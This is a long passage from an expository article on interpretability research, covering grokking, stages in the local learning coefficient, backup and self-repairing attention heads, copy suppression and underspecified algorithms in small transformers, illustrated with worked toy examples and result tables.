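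Recording the loss on each training sum separately would not help much. Losses cannot be negative, so when their average is close to zero, nearly all of them must be too, and large rises and falls cannot be cancelling out. This argument does not apply to the test sums, because their average loss was high during circuit formation. The loss could have fallen on some of them and risen on others.

Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, seems to drive both later phases. The trigonometric mechanism solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation requires, so the network can reduce its weights without losing accuracy on the training data. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking on this task without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

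The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and more sharply during clean-up. Anyone can compute this sum without understanding the network, so it was a visible sign that the network was changing while the losses were flat. It would not have been enough to identify the change, because many changes can shrink the weights.

The special losses identify the change only because the researchers already knew the five frequencies from the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive progress measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. If a mechanism using other frequencies had formed earlier in training and then disappeared, the restricted loss would probably have missed it.

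The measures may not even transfer to another network trained on the same task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical groups, including the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The networks consistently used the same general algorithm, but which parts they learned, and in what order, varied between training runs. Around epoch 250, one network learned the part that tracks whether a rearrangement is even or odd, and it learned the other part it used around epoch 50,000. A progress measure built from one run could therefore track parts that the network in the next run doesn't learn.

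### Stages in the local learning coefficient

Estimating the LLC does not require knowing a model's mechanism. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated it throughout the training of two models. One was the 3-million-weight language model that later studies examined with susceptibilities. The other had about 52,000 weights and performed in-context linear regression, which means predicting y for a new x from several examples of a linear relationship between x and y in the input.

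The researchers smoothed the LLC curve and placed a boundary wherever it briefly levelled off, which divided each model's training into five stages. The table shows how much the loss and the LLC changed during each stage. The regression model's loss is a squared error, so its size can't be compared with that of the language model's loss.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the researchers found |
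|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which tokens commonly follow each token |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common longer sequences; uses position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
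| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many normalisation weights shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The shrinking spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

The ends of LR1 and LR2 were clear in the regression model's loss curve. The later boundaries, and those of the language model, were much harder to see. LR3 and LR4 together accounted for less than 5 per cent of the fall in the regression model's loss, but the model's LLC fell by 56 over the same period.

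The shrinking weights may explain part of that fall. Once a normalisation weight is zero, some weights in the next layer can vary freely without affecting the output. Freeing one direction along which the loss had been quadratic lowers the LLC by ½, so freeing about 88 such directions would account for the drop of 44.1 in LR4. The weights shrank even though the researchers used no weight decay.

During LR3 and LR4 the model became slightly better on typical inputs but worse at using the examples when the inputs were unusually large. Someone could have detected this decline by measuring the loss on such inputs, but only if they had thought to test them.

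LLC estimates are noisy, and some of these changes are small. For the regression model, repeating the estimate gave a standard deviation of about 4.2, so the difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation of about 5.9. The change in LR4 is more than seven of these standard deviations, the change in LR3 about two, and the change in LR5 less than one. The stages were identified from smoothed curves over many checkpoints, so they are more reliable than this comparison suggests. All five stages appeared in each of five regression runs, and the first four appeared in each of five language-model runs. LM5 sometimes split further, but Hoogland and colleagues considered its estimates too noisy to interpret.

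Curvature measurements were less useful. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and the sum of all its eigenvalues revealed only one of the regression model's four boundaries. These measures depend mostly on the steepest directions, but the shrinking weights flatten other directions.

Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to affect the LLC enough to produce a separate stage. They needed other measurements to find out what changed in each stage. Since they found nothing significant in LM5, we don't know whether the loss fell by 0.34 nats during that stage through many small improvements or through a mechanism they didn't test for.

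It is also unclear whether the LLC would reveal the circuit that forms before grokking. The LLC can follow the validation loss, but Nanda and colleagues' test loss was flat while the circuit formed.

### One solution replacing another

Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect some late replacements. For a solution with loss L and LLC λ, Watanabe's free energy formula is approximately

F ≈ n·L + λ·ln n

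where n is the number of data samples. The Bayesian posterior favours the solution with the lowest F. With little data, a simple solution can win despite its higher loss. As n grows, the loss term comes to dominate and a more complex, more accurate solution takes over.

Suppose the accurate solution has an LLC 20 higher than the simpler one and a loss 0.01 lower. The posterior then switches to it at about 20,000 samples. If the loss is only 0.001 lower, the switch comes at about 250,000 samples. For the same difference in LLC, a later switch therefore brings a smaller drop in loss, which is harder to see in the loss curve.

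*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to transformers with 2.65 million weights. Each training sequence contained 16 examples generated by one of M fixed linear relationships, called tasks. A model can solve this in two ways. It can use ridge regression, which estimates the relationship from the examples and works for any task. It can also memorise the M tasks and average them according to how well each fits the examples, which is more accurate on the training tasks but fails on new ones.

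Models trained on few tasks moved directly towards the memorising solution, while those trained on 362 or more reached ridge regression and stayed there. Models trained on 16 to 128 tasks approached ridge regression first, then moved towards the memorising solution. Their loss on new tasks fell and then rose, with the minimum at step 9,200 for 64 tasks and step 14,700 for 128, fairly early in a run of 150,000 steps. The change would be easy to miss in the training loss, because the two solutions' losses on the training tasks become more similar as the number of tasks grows.

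Splitting the loss by position would probably make the difference between the two solutions easier to see. Their predictions differ most on the first few examples of a sequence, before there is enough information to determine the task, and are similar by the end. Averaging the loss over all 16 positions dilutes this difference.

Carroll and colleagues also detected the change without using losses. They recorded every model's outputs on the same 512 sequences at 2,203 checkpoints and ran a single principal component analysis on all the outputs. The second component roughly separated ridge regression from memorisation, although the analysis used no information about either solution. But the first two components explained only 27.5 per cent of the variance, and random walks can produce similar curves and turning points. The researchers trusted the turning points because they coincided with those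 in the loss on new tasks.

Their LLC evidence is less direct, because they estimated the LLC only for fully trained models, not along each run. The memorising solution's LLC rose with the number of tasks. It passed the LLC of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the temporary ridge solution began to appear, as the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that every model eventually leaves ridge regression, and models trained on many tasks never did. These experiments therefore do not show that an LLC curve would have revealed the replacement as it happened.

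Grokking goes in the opposite direction, from a complex solution to a simpler one with a similar training loss. The two main terms of the formula would favour the simpler solution from the start, so they cannot explain why the network memorises first. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the smaller terms they left out may matter.

### Tracking features through the training of larger models

Researchers can also look for late changes in a network's internal activity. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) did this in *Crosscoding Through Time* for three language models, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, each with about a billion weights. They used crosscoders, a variant of sparse autoencoders that describes several checkpoints with one shared list of features. With a shared list, researchers can follow a feature through training, which is difficult if each checkpoint has its own list.

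The researchers trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on activity from each model's middle layer. They then estimated how much each feature helped the model choose the correct verb form, as in "the women are" rather than "the women is". To do this, they approximated the effect of setting the feature to zero at each checkpoint. Dividing the size of the effect at one checkpoint by the total over all three gives that checkpoint's share. Some of the results for Pythia, after training on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, were:

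| What activates the feature | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Compound nouns, mainly in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Names and titles of several words | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
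| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia's accuracy on this task passed 90 per cent by 4 billion tokens and then stayed stable, but the features that contributed to it still changed a great deal, broadly from particular words and word pieces towards more general categories. In OLMo, the middle layer's activity continued to change up to 3 trillion tokens, although accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion.

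Bayazit and colleagues did not show that the features changed while the loss was flat, because they reported accuracy, which depends only on which verb form is more probable. The loss can keep falling after accuracy levels off. In the smaller Pythia-160M, for instance, Dahiya and Blondin measured a fall of about 1 nat between roughly 2 billion and 21 billion tokens. Measuring the loss on the same verbs at the same checkpoints would show how much of the late change in features came with better predictions.

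The shares are also relative, so a feature with a tiny effect at every checkpoint can have a share of 0.99 at one of them. Bayazit and colleagues reduced this problem by examining the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. Replacing a layer's activity with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss, mostly by less than 0.2 nats. That increase is small for a whole layer, but the reconstruction could easily omit a mechanism that lowers the average loss by a thousandth of a nat.

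### Checkpoints, learning rates and rare tokens

Late changes are easy to miss if the checkpoints are far apart. Someone who estimated the LLC of Hoogland and colleagues' language model only at steps 900, 8,500 and 17,000 would see it rise by 20.9 and then by 8.6, and would miss the fall during LM3. With Pythia's usual spacing of 1,000 steps, a stage as short as LM3 would contain only two checkpoints.

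A temporary mechanism can form and vanish between two checkpoints. The compound-noun feature in the table was important at 4 billion tokens but not at 1 billion or 286 billion, and any similar feature that existed only at 50 billion would have been missed. Even with many checkpoints, their spacing affects the results. When Carroll and colleagues repeated their principal component analysis with only evenly spaced checkpoints, the trajectories looked quite different from those for the full set. Logarithmically spaced checkpoints, which are denser early in training, gave results close to the full set's.

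Engineers often lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which can reduce the loss on many tokens at once without any new mechanism forming. Each training step uses a random batch of data, so the weights jitter around the minimum. Near a quadratic minimum, if the steps are small, this jitter adds loss in proportion to the learning rate. If it adds 0.1 nats, cutting the learning rate to a tenth removes about 0.09. A clustering algorithm could then group many unrelated tokens because their losses fell together.

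Hoogland and colleagues raised the regression model's learning rate for the first half of training and lowered it for the second, so the rate was falling throughout LR5, the model's last stage. The small drop in loss during LR5 may therefore reflect less jitter, which would fit with their finding no significant change in the model. The same explanation does not work for LM5, because they kept the language model's learning rate constant.

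Averaging the weights of several neighbouring checkpoints from just before the learning rate falls removes much of the jitter without further training. If the averaged model's loss on a group of tokens is already as low as the loss reached after the learning rate falls, the later drop is poor evidence that the model learned something new.

Another option is to compare runs at the same training loss instead of the same step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this on small artificial tasks in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*. Most of the differences between runs with different learning rates disappeared, but runs that differed in how strongly the optimiser rescaled the updates to individual weights still had different internal patterns of updates. Matching the loss can thus separate faster progress from a different kind of learning, although it does not identify the mechanisms involved.

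Changes that affect only rare tokens remain hard to detect even with closely spaced checkpoints and a constant learning rate. If a skill lowers the loss by 1 nat on one token in 22,000, as the thousandth most common skill might under Michaud and colleagues' estimate, the average loss falls by 0.000045 nats. About 7,500 such skills would account for LM5's fall of 0.34 nats. A long, smooth decline could therefore contain thousands of separate changes, each too small to produce its own stage in the LLC.

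## Redundant and cancelling components

Two parts of a network can do the same job, or one part can undo some of what another does. The losses depend only on what the parts produce together, so they may not show how the parts divide the work. In a network with just two weights, changing this division can leave all four signals unchanged.

### Two weights with the same sum

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight a along one path and by a weight b along another, then adds the results. Its output is (a + b)x, and the correct output is x. If the average of x² is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the aggregate loss is

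L = (a + b − 1)² / 2

Every pair of weights that sums to 1 has zero loss. At (1, 0), path a produces the whole output, and at (0, 1), path b does. At (1/2, 1/2), each path produces half. At (1 + k, −k), with k positive, path a produces too much and path b subtracts the excess. All four settings lie on one level set and compute the same function, so the loss on each input is zero in every case.

The valley in this model has the same shape all along the level set, unlike in the earlier toy model, which multiplied its two weights. If the sampler moves a by s and b by t, the loss becomes (s + t)²/2 wherever on the line it started, and the pull towards the trained weights also depends only on s and t. A different starting point therefore only shifts the local posterior along the line. The LLC is the same at all four settings, and so is each path's susceptibility to every input.

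Setting weights to zero does tell the four settings apart:

| Weights (a, b) | Rise in loss without a | Rise without b | Rise without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| (1 + k, −k) | (1 + k)²/2 | k²/2 | 1/2 |

The increase in loss from removing both paths, minus the increases from removing each one alone, equals ab. This difference is positive when the paths contribute in the same direction, negative when they cancel, and zero when one contributes nothing. Three ablations are therefore enough to distinguish these cases, which no number of samples drawn near the trained weights could do.

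Loss curves can still expose cancelling paths that form at different times. If a grows to 1 + k while b is zero, the loss rises to k²/2, then falls as b corrects the excess. Something similar happened in Dahiya and Blondin's experiment, where Pythia-160M copied the wrong name until other heads learned to suppress it. But if a and b move together along the line, the loss never changes.

### Paths with two weights each

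An attention head applies two matrices in turn, one that reads a value from a position in the text and one that writes the result into the residual stream. A closer model therefore gives each path two weights instead of one, so that a = a₁a₂ and b = b₁b₂.

The curvature of the loss along path a's weights is now a₁² + a₂², which varies from one setting to another. If both weights are zero, so is the curvature, because moving either weight alone leaves the product at zero. With Baker and colleagues' sampling settings, and only one path's weights varying at a time, the LLC estimates are roughly as follows:

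| Weights of path a | Weights of path b | What the paths contribute | Estimate for a | Estimate for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.083 | 0.0002 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.083 | 0.045 |
| 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 1.41, 1.41 | 1, −1 | 2 and −1 | 0.143 | 0.083 |

The estimates now differ by a factor of 500 between a path that produces all of the output and a path with both weights at zero. But a path that contributes nothing because only one of its weights is zero, as in the second row, has the same estimate as a path that produces half of the output. The sign of a contribution doesn't affect the estimate, which is 0.083 for both the path that contributes 1 and the path that contributes −1. The exact LLC of each path is 1/2 in every row, so all these differences come from the finite spread of the draws.

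Whether these signals reveal a division of labour therefore depends on the parametrisation, which is how the weights combine to produce the function. Weight decay might help in practice, because it tends to shrink both weights of an unnecessary path. Language models add a further complication because their heads, unlike the paths in this example, can react to one another.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

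The best-studied case comes from GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how it performs the same two-name task that Dahiya and Blondin used, in which the model must give the recipient's name instead of repeating the giver's. The recipient's logit, the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, was on average 3.56 higher than the giver's.

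Three heads, which the researchers called "name movers", attend to the recipient's name and copy it to the output. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had begun to do the copying. The researchers called the eight with the strongest effect "backup name movers". Before the replacement, four of these had closely resembled name movers and the other four had behaved differently.

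Two more heads, the negative name movers, attend to the recipient's name and lower its logit. When the researchers reversed the sign of these heads' outputs, the name each head attended to ranked among the top five tokens 98 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads make the model's predictions less confident because a confident mistake incurs a high loss.

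To check whether their 26-head circuit was complete, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. A complete circuit should behave like the full model whichever heads are removed. The two stayed similar when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the logit differences diverge by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. So the circuit reproduced most of the model's behaviour but left out parts that could matter a great deal.

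### The Hydra effect and self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports behaviour similar to that of the backup heads in a 7-billion-weight model from the Chinchilla family trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout was responsible for the backup heads, because it switches off random parts of a network during training and so could reward spare capacity.

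Researchers removed one layer at a time from a language model while it completed 1,209 factual prompts. After some attention layers were removed, a later attention layer contributed more to the model's top prediction. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the top prediction also lowered it less. When a middle layer was removed, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

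Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the search to single heads and ordinary text. They began with a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. They doubted that a single mechanism could explain it.

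Part of the repair comes from the network's last normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head enlarges the rest by 2 per cent. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, so it falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that this effect restores around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers.

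Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally oppose the head. For example, if an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few such neurons often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most active of the last layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. But the neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent of the tokens.

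### Copy suppression

A component that opposes others can have a useful function of its own. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of GPT-2 Small's two negative name movers on general web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because the word has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers restricted the head to this behaviour, it kept 76.9 per cent of its direct effect on the model's predictions.

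Even so, removing the head, one of the most thoroughly explained components in any language model, raised the average loss by less than 0.02 nats, from about 3.03. The increase was small partly because suppressing the copied word helps when that word would have been wrong and hurts when it would have been right, so the head's effects on different tokens offset each other.

Suppression also produces self-repair, because a suppressing head has less to suppress once a copying head is removed. In the two-name task, the negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the response to removing the name movers. When the name movers predict a name, the negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit, while the backup heads, which would raise its logit, attend to it less.

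The negative heads also back each other up. Without the earlier head, the logit of a word it would have suppressed stays high, so the later head suppresses that word more strongly. The model therefore has two redundant components that cancel others, and ablating either one alone understates what it does.

### Removing one part at a time

In the two-weight example, ablation always showed which path was working. To see how it can fail, let the second path supply only what the first leaves undone:

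output = ax + b(x − ax)

The loss is now (1 − a)²(1 − b)²/2. At (1, 0), removing path a raises the loss by 1/2. At (1, 1), removing either path alone leaves the loss unchanged, but removing both raises it by 1/2. A researcher who ablates one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, although path a produces the whole output.

Susceptibilities also fail to distinguish a redundant component from an idle one. At (1, 1), changing a leaves the loss at zero as long as b stays at 1. Path a's LLC estimate and all its susceptibilities are therefore exactly zero, as they would be for an idle component, and so are path b's. If training moved the network from (1, 0) to (1, 1), path a's susceptibilities would drop to zero even though it still did the same work. The change would be visible, but it would look as if path a had lost its function rather than gained a backup.

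Letting the sampler move both paths at once adds little information. The estimated LLC is about 0.0002 at (1, 1), compared with 0.045 at (1, 0), because small errors in two redundant paths hardly affect the output. Removing both paths completely is much more informative.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They construct a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activity, gradients and effect when removed alone, so no score based on such measurements of the intact model can distinguish them. They instead measure each component's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen set of primary components removed, and rank the components by how much the effect grows.

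They tested this on GPT-2 Small, with the three name movers as the primary set. Removing these heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57, but removing the backups as well caused 1.9 times the drop expected from the heads' separate effects. The table shows how well different scores ranked the eight known backups above the other heads. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance.

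| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best of the methods that use only the intact model | 0.665 |
| Growth in effect once the name movers are gone | 0.941 |
| The same, after removing other sets of three heads | 0.40 |

The other sets of three heads did similar damage to the task and lay at similar depths, so the method responds to which circuit is missing, not only to how much task performance drops. Its weakness for a task-agnostic search is that someone has to supply the primary set. GPT-2 Small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, and the backups appear only when the right set is removed.

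Ablating one component before measuring susceptibilities might help in the same way. In the example above, setting a to zero leaves b at a minimum with a curvature of 1, so path b's susceptibilities become measurable. In a real model, a researcher could ablate one head and then compute the susceptibilities of the others. But the remaining weights would probably not be at a minimum after the ablation, and the slope of the loss could then dominate the result.

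### Whether self-repair is an artefact

All these findings come from interventions, and heads are never ablated in normal use. Removing one can produce internal activity that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that many apparent repairs may be uninteresting side effects of this. For example, the normalisation step would enlarge whatever remained, whether or not it was related to the missing head. If most self-repair were of this kind, it would be an artefact of ablation and not evidence of redundant mechanisms.

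Some recent experiments stay closer to natural conditions. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of removing these neurons, they adjusted their activity in steps, from its normal value (a dose λ of 1) to the value it has on the opposite statement (λ = −1). They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the correct answer. For most of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

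E(λ) = own + γλ

A backup that switched on only after the signal had gone would show a bend instead of a straight line. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope that was reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, meaning they supported the answer more, or opposed it less, as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9 per cent of the component's range. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the compensation is always present in the intact model and that ablation only exposes it. They had selected components whose outputs favour or disfavour words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of negative slopes may differ among other components.

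Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation checked. This need not contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30 per cent, because swapping one natural value for another changes the size of the residual stream less than removing a head does.

Their result doesn't make backups easy to find in an intact model. In the example with the output ax + b(x − ax), path b contributes b(1 − a)x, which decreases linearly as a increases and is zero when a is 1. Two components can therefore be permanently connected even though one is a backup that contributes nothing until the other fails.

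Components also cancel each other in networks that nobody has altered. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write into the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed how much one layer wrote, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. The effect was absent from OLMo 7B at 5 per cent of its training, had begun to appear by 21 per cent and then grew stronger, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. GPT-2 is one of the two families without the effect, so the effect cannot explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

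The artefact objection therefore applies to particular measurements, especially those that set a head's output to zero, but not to cancellation in general. Copy suppression improves predictions on ordinary text, and Rushing and Nanda point out that some backup name movers copy names there too. There is much less reason to think that models compensate for damage as such. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that several processes are involved even in one model. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one, the backup response grew and copy suppression fell almost to zero. But when they only blocked the direct paths from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, the backup heads among these hardly responded, while the suppressing heads did. The backup heads must therefore have been reacting to some other change in the network.

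### What the sign of a susceptibility adds

Susceptibilities can help identify cancelling components because they have a sign for every token, whereas an average ablation effect mixes the tokens a head helps with and those it hurts. Positive values suggest suppression, so a head that opposes a pattern should have positive susceptibilities on tokens that follow the pattern. In the small transformer that Baker and colleagues studied, the induction circuit tended to express repeated sequences, and the other heads tended to suppress them.

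In one passage of legal text, the positive susceptibilities of a head outside the induction circuit clearly marked the repeated sequences. Neither the original loss on each token nor the change in loss after setting the head's output to zero showed this pattern.

The sign of a susceptibility doesn't show which way a component pushes the prediction. In the two-weight example at (1 + k, −k), path b pushes every output in the wrong direction, yet its susceptibilities are identical to path a's, sign included. The sign shows only whether a token's loss tends to move in the same direction as the aggregate loss when the component is disturbed. Consistent with this, Baker and colleagues found no simple relation in a preliminary comparison between susceptibility signs and the suppression neurons that other researchers had identified from direct effects on logits.

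With two weights per path, the estimator can give an idle path the wrong sign. If both of the idle path's weights are zero, its covariance is negligible. The rest of the estimate reflects how much the prediction worsens when all weights move, and it has the opposite sign to the working path's susceptibility. The raw value is about a thousand times smaller, but rescaling the columns to equal spread removes that difference. The idle path would then seem to suppress exactly the inputs that the working path helps with, unless sampling noise hid both.

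### New information or noise

Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with ablation effects by plotting them for two heads on two datasets, computer code and mathematics problems. The correlations were near zero, which they reasonably take as a sign that susceptibilities are not redundant. However, random numbers would also have very small correlations with ablation effects.

Noise lowers a correlation in a predictable way:

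observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ · r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning each one's correlation with an independent repeat of itself. Suppose the true correlation is −0.8 and the ablation effects are measured exactly. If the susceptibilities had a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation would be −0.4. For it to be −0.08, their reliability would have to be about 0.01. Noise alone could therefore explain a very small correlation only if the individual estimates were extremely unreliable.

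A check by Baker and colleagues supports the average per-token susceptibilities much more than the individual values. They averaged the values for each head and dataset, and compared the averages with susceptibilities they had estimated for whole datasets in a separate run. The correlation was 0.958, and the slope was 9.794, where theory predicts 10. But averaging reduces noise. If the independent noise in each token's value were ten times as large as the real differences between tokens, the reliability of the individual values would be about 0.01, yet the noise in an average over 163,680 tokens would be only about a fortieth of those differences.

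The noise isn't independent across tokens, because every token's estimate uses the same draws. An unlucky set of draws shifts the estimates for tokens with similar losses in similar ways, so clusters that make sense to a reader could appear even if the sampler measured the head's response badly. Patterns that recur with new networks and new draws, as the one for the induction circuit did, are better evidence. But that recurrence is weaker evidence about the rest of the table. It is also weaker evidence about redundancy, since Rushing and Nanda's informal impression is that induction heads have no backups.

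A strong correlation would not have shown that the two methods detect the same things either. In the two-weight example at (1, 0), removing path a raises the loss on an input by x²/2, and path a's susceptibility falls linearly with x², so the correlation across inputs is exactly −1. The correlation is also −1 at (1 + k, −k), even though only ablation can distinguish the two settings. Correlations across tokens within one component therefore don't show whether a method can distinguish one division of labour from another.

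Measuring the reliability of the susceptibility estimates would take little compute. Baker and colleagues could estimate each token's susceptibility from two of their four sampling chains and correlate these estimates with those from the other two. High agreement would show that the small correlations with ablation are not mainly due to noise, although all four chains could still share a bias from the sampler's settings.

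GPT-2 Small would be a good model for testing redundancy directly, because its name movers, backups and negative heads are already known. Researchers could measure the susceptibilities of all 13 heads to the recipient's name, then remove the name movers and measure the rest again. If the backups are close to dormant, their susceptibilities should be small in the intact model and grow once the name movers are gone, while those of the negative heads should shrink.

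## Different algorithms that predict the training data equally well

Two networks can learn different algorithms that give the same answers on all the training data. Researchers call this underspecification, because the data do not determine which algorithm the network learns. The difference shows only on other inputs, so a method that measures the networks only on data like the training data can easily miss it.

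Suppose the two paths in the earlier two-weight example now take different features, x₁ and x₂, as input, so that the output is ax₁ + bx₂, and let the correct output be x₁. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example, the training loss is still (a + b − 1)²/2. The settings (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore still have the same losses, LLCs and susceptibilities on the training data. But when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs −1.

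### Three kinds of agreement

Two networks with the same aggregate loss can be related in three ways:

| How the networks are related | Per-token losses on the training data | Losses on other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| They compute the same function by different means | equal | equal |
| They make the same predictions only on the training data | equal | different for some inputs |
| They have the same average loss but different per-token losses | different | usually different |

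Per-token losses on the training data can distinguish networks that have the same average loss but do better on different tokens. If the networks make the same predictions on the training data but not elsewhere, researchers have to find an input on which they disagree. If they compute the same function, their outputs never differ, so researchers have to examine the weights, internal activity or the effects of ablation. For example, *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reports that transformers trained on a bracket language fitted it with over 99 per cent accuracy even when every head had to spread its attention evenly. A network can therefore match brackets with or without an interpretable attention pattern.

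Real networks do not always fit neatly into one row. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that transformers learn modular addition in two ways. The "clock" adds two angles, as in the trigonometric mechanism described earlier. The "pizza" averages the two numbers' positions on a circle and works out the answer from the direction of the midpoint. For numbers modulo 59, its score for the correct answer on one circle contains the factor

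|cos(πk(a − b)/59)|

where k is the circle's frequency. The score is therefore lower when a and b lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. Two networks could both get every sum right and still have different losses on individual sums.

More recent work disputes that these are different algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined networks that Zhong's team had trained. In both kinds, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed nearly the same disc, and two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of their variance. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes a single abstract algorithm behind both, with differences in the details. So whether two networks count as using the same mechanism can depend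 on how abstractly a researcher describes it, even when all the weights are known.

### Two rules for matching brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject sequences of up to 40 brackets. They deliberately chose training data that two different rules classify perfectly. The nesting rule accepts a sequence if it has equally many opening and closing brackets and, reading from the left, never has more closing than opening ones. The counting rule checks only that the totals are equal. The rules disagree about sequences such as ))((, so the researchers left all such sequences out of the training data. Half of the 200,000 training sequences satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither.

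To find out which rule each network had learned, Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 sequences of the omitted kind. A network that checks nesting should reject them all, and one that counts should accept them all. The researchers trained 15 networks, with different starting weights and data orders, for each combination of depth (one to three layers), heads per layer (two or four), and weight decay (three levels).

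All 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences of the kind used in training. On the kind left out of training, 66 networks accepted every sequence and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent. Only three of those 28 rejected every sequence, so most of the networks described as having learned the nesting rule followed it only approximately. No one-layer network learned the rule. In deeper networks the outcome depended partly on chance, and in the most extreme cases changing only the starting weights or the data order changed the share of rejected sequences by more than 90 percentage points.

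The networks' attention on training-like sequences helped predict which rule they had learned, while their accuracy on those sequences did not. Some attention heads separated positions where more brackets had closed than opened from all other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the omitted sequences. However, about a third of the networks that rejected most of the omitted sequences had no such head.

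These heads did not always implement the rule. When Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, networks with the most common type of these heads tended to reject more of the omitted sequences. The attention pattern helped predict which rule a network followed, even where it interfered with following that rule.

### Using geometry to choose between the rules

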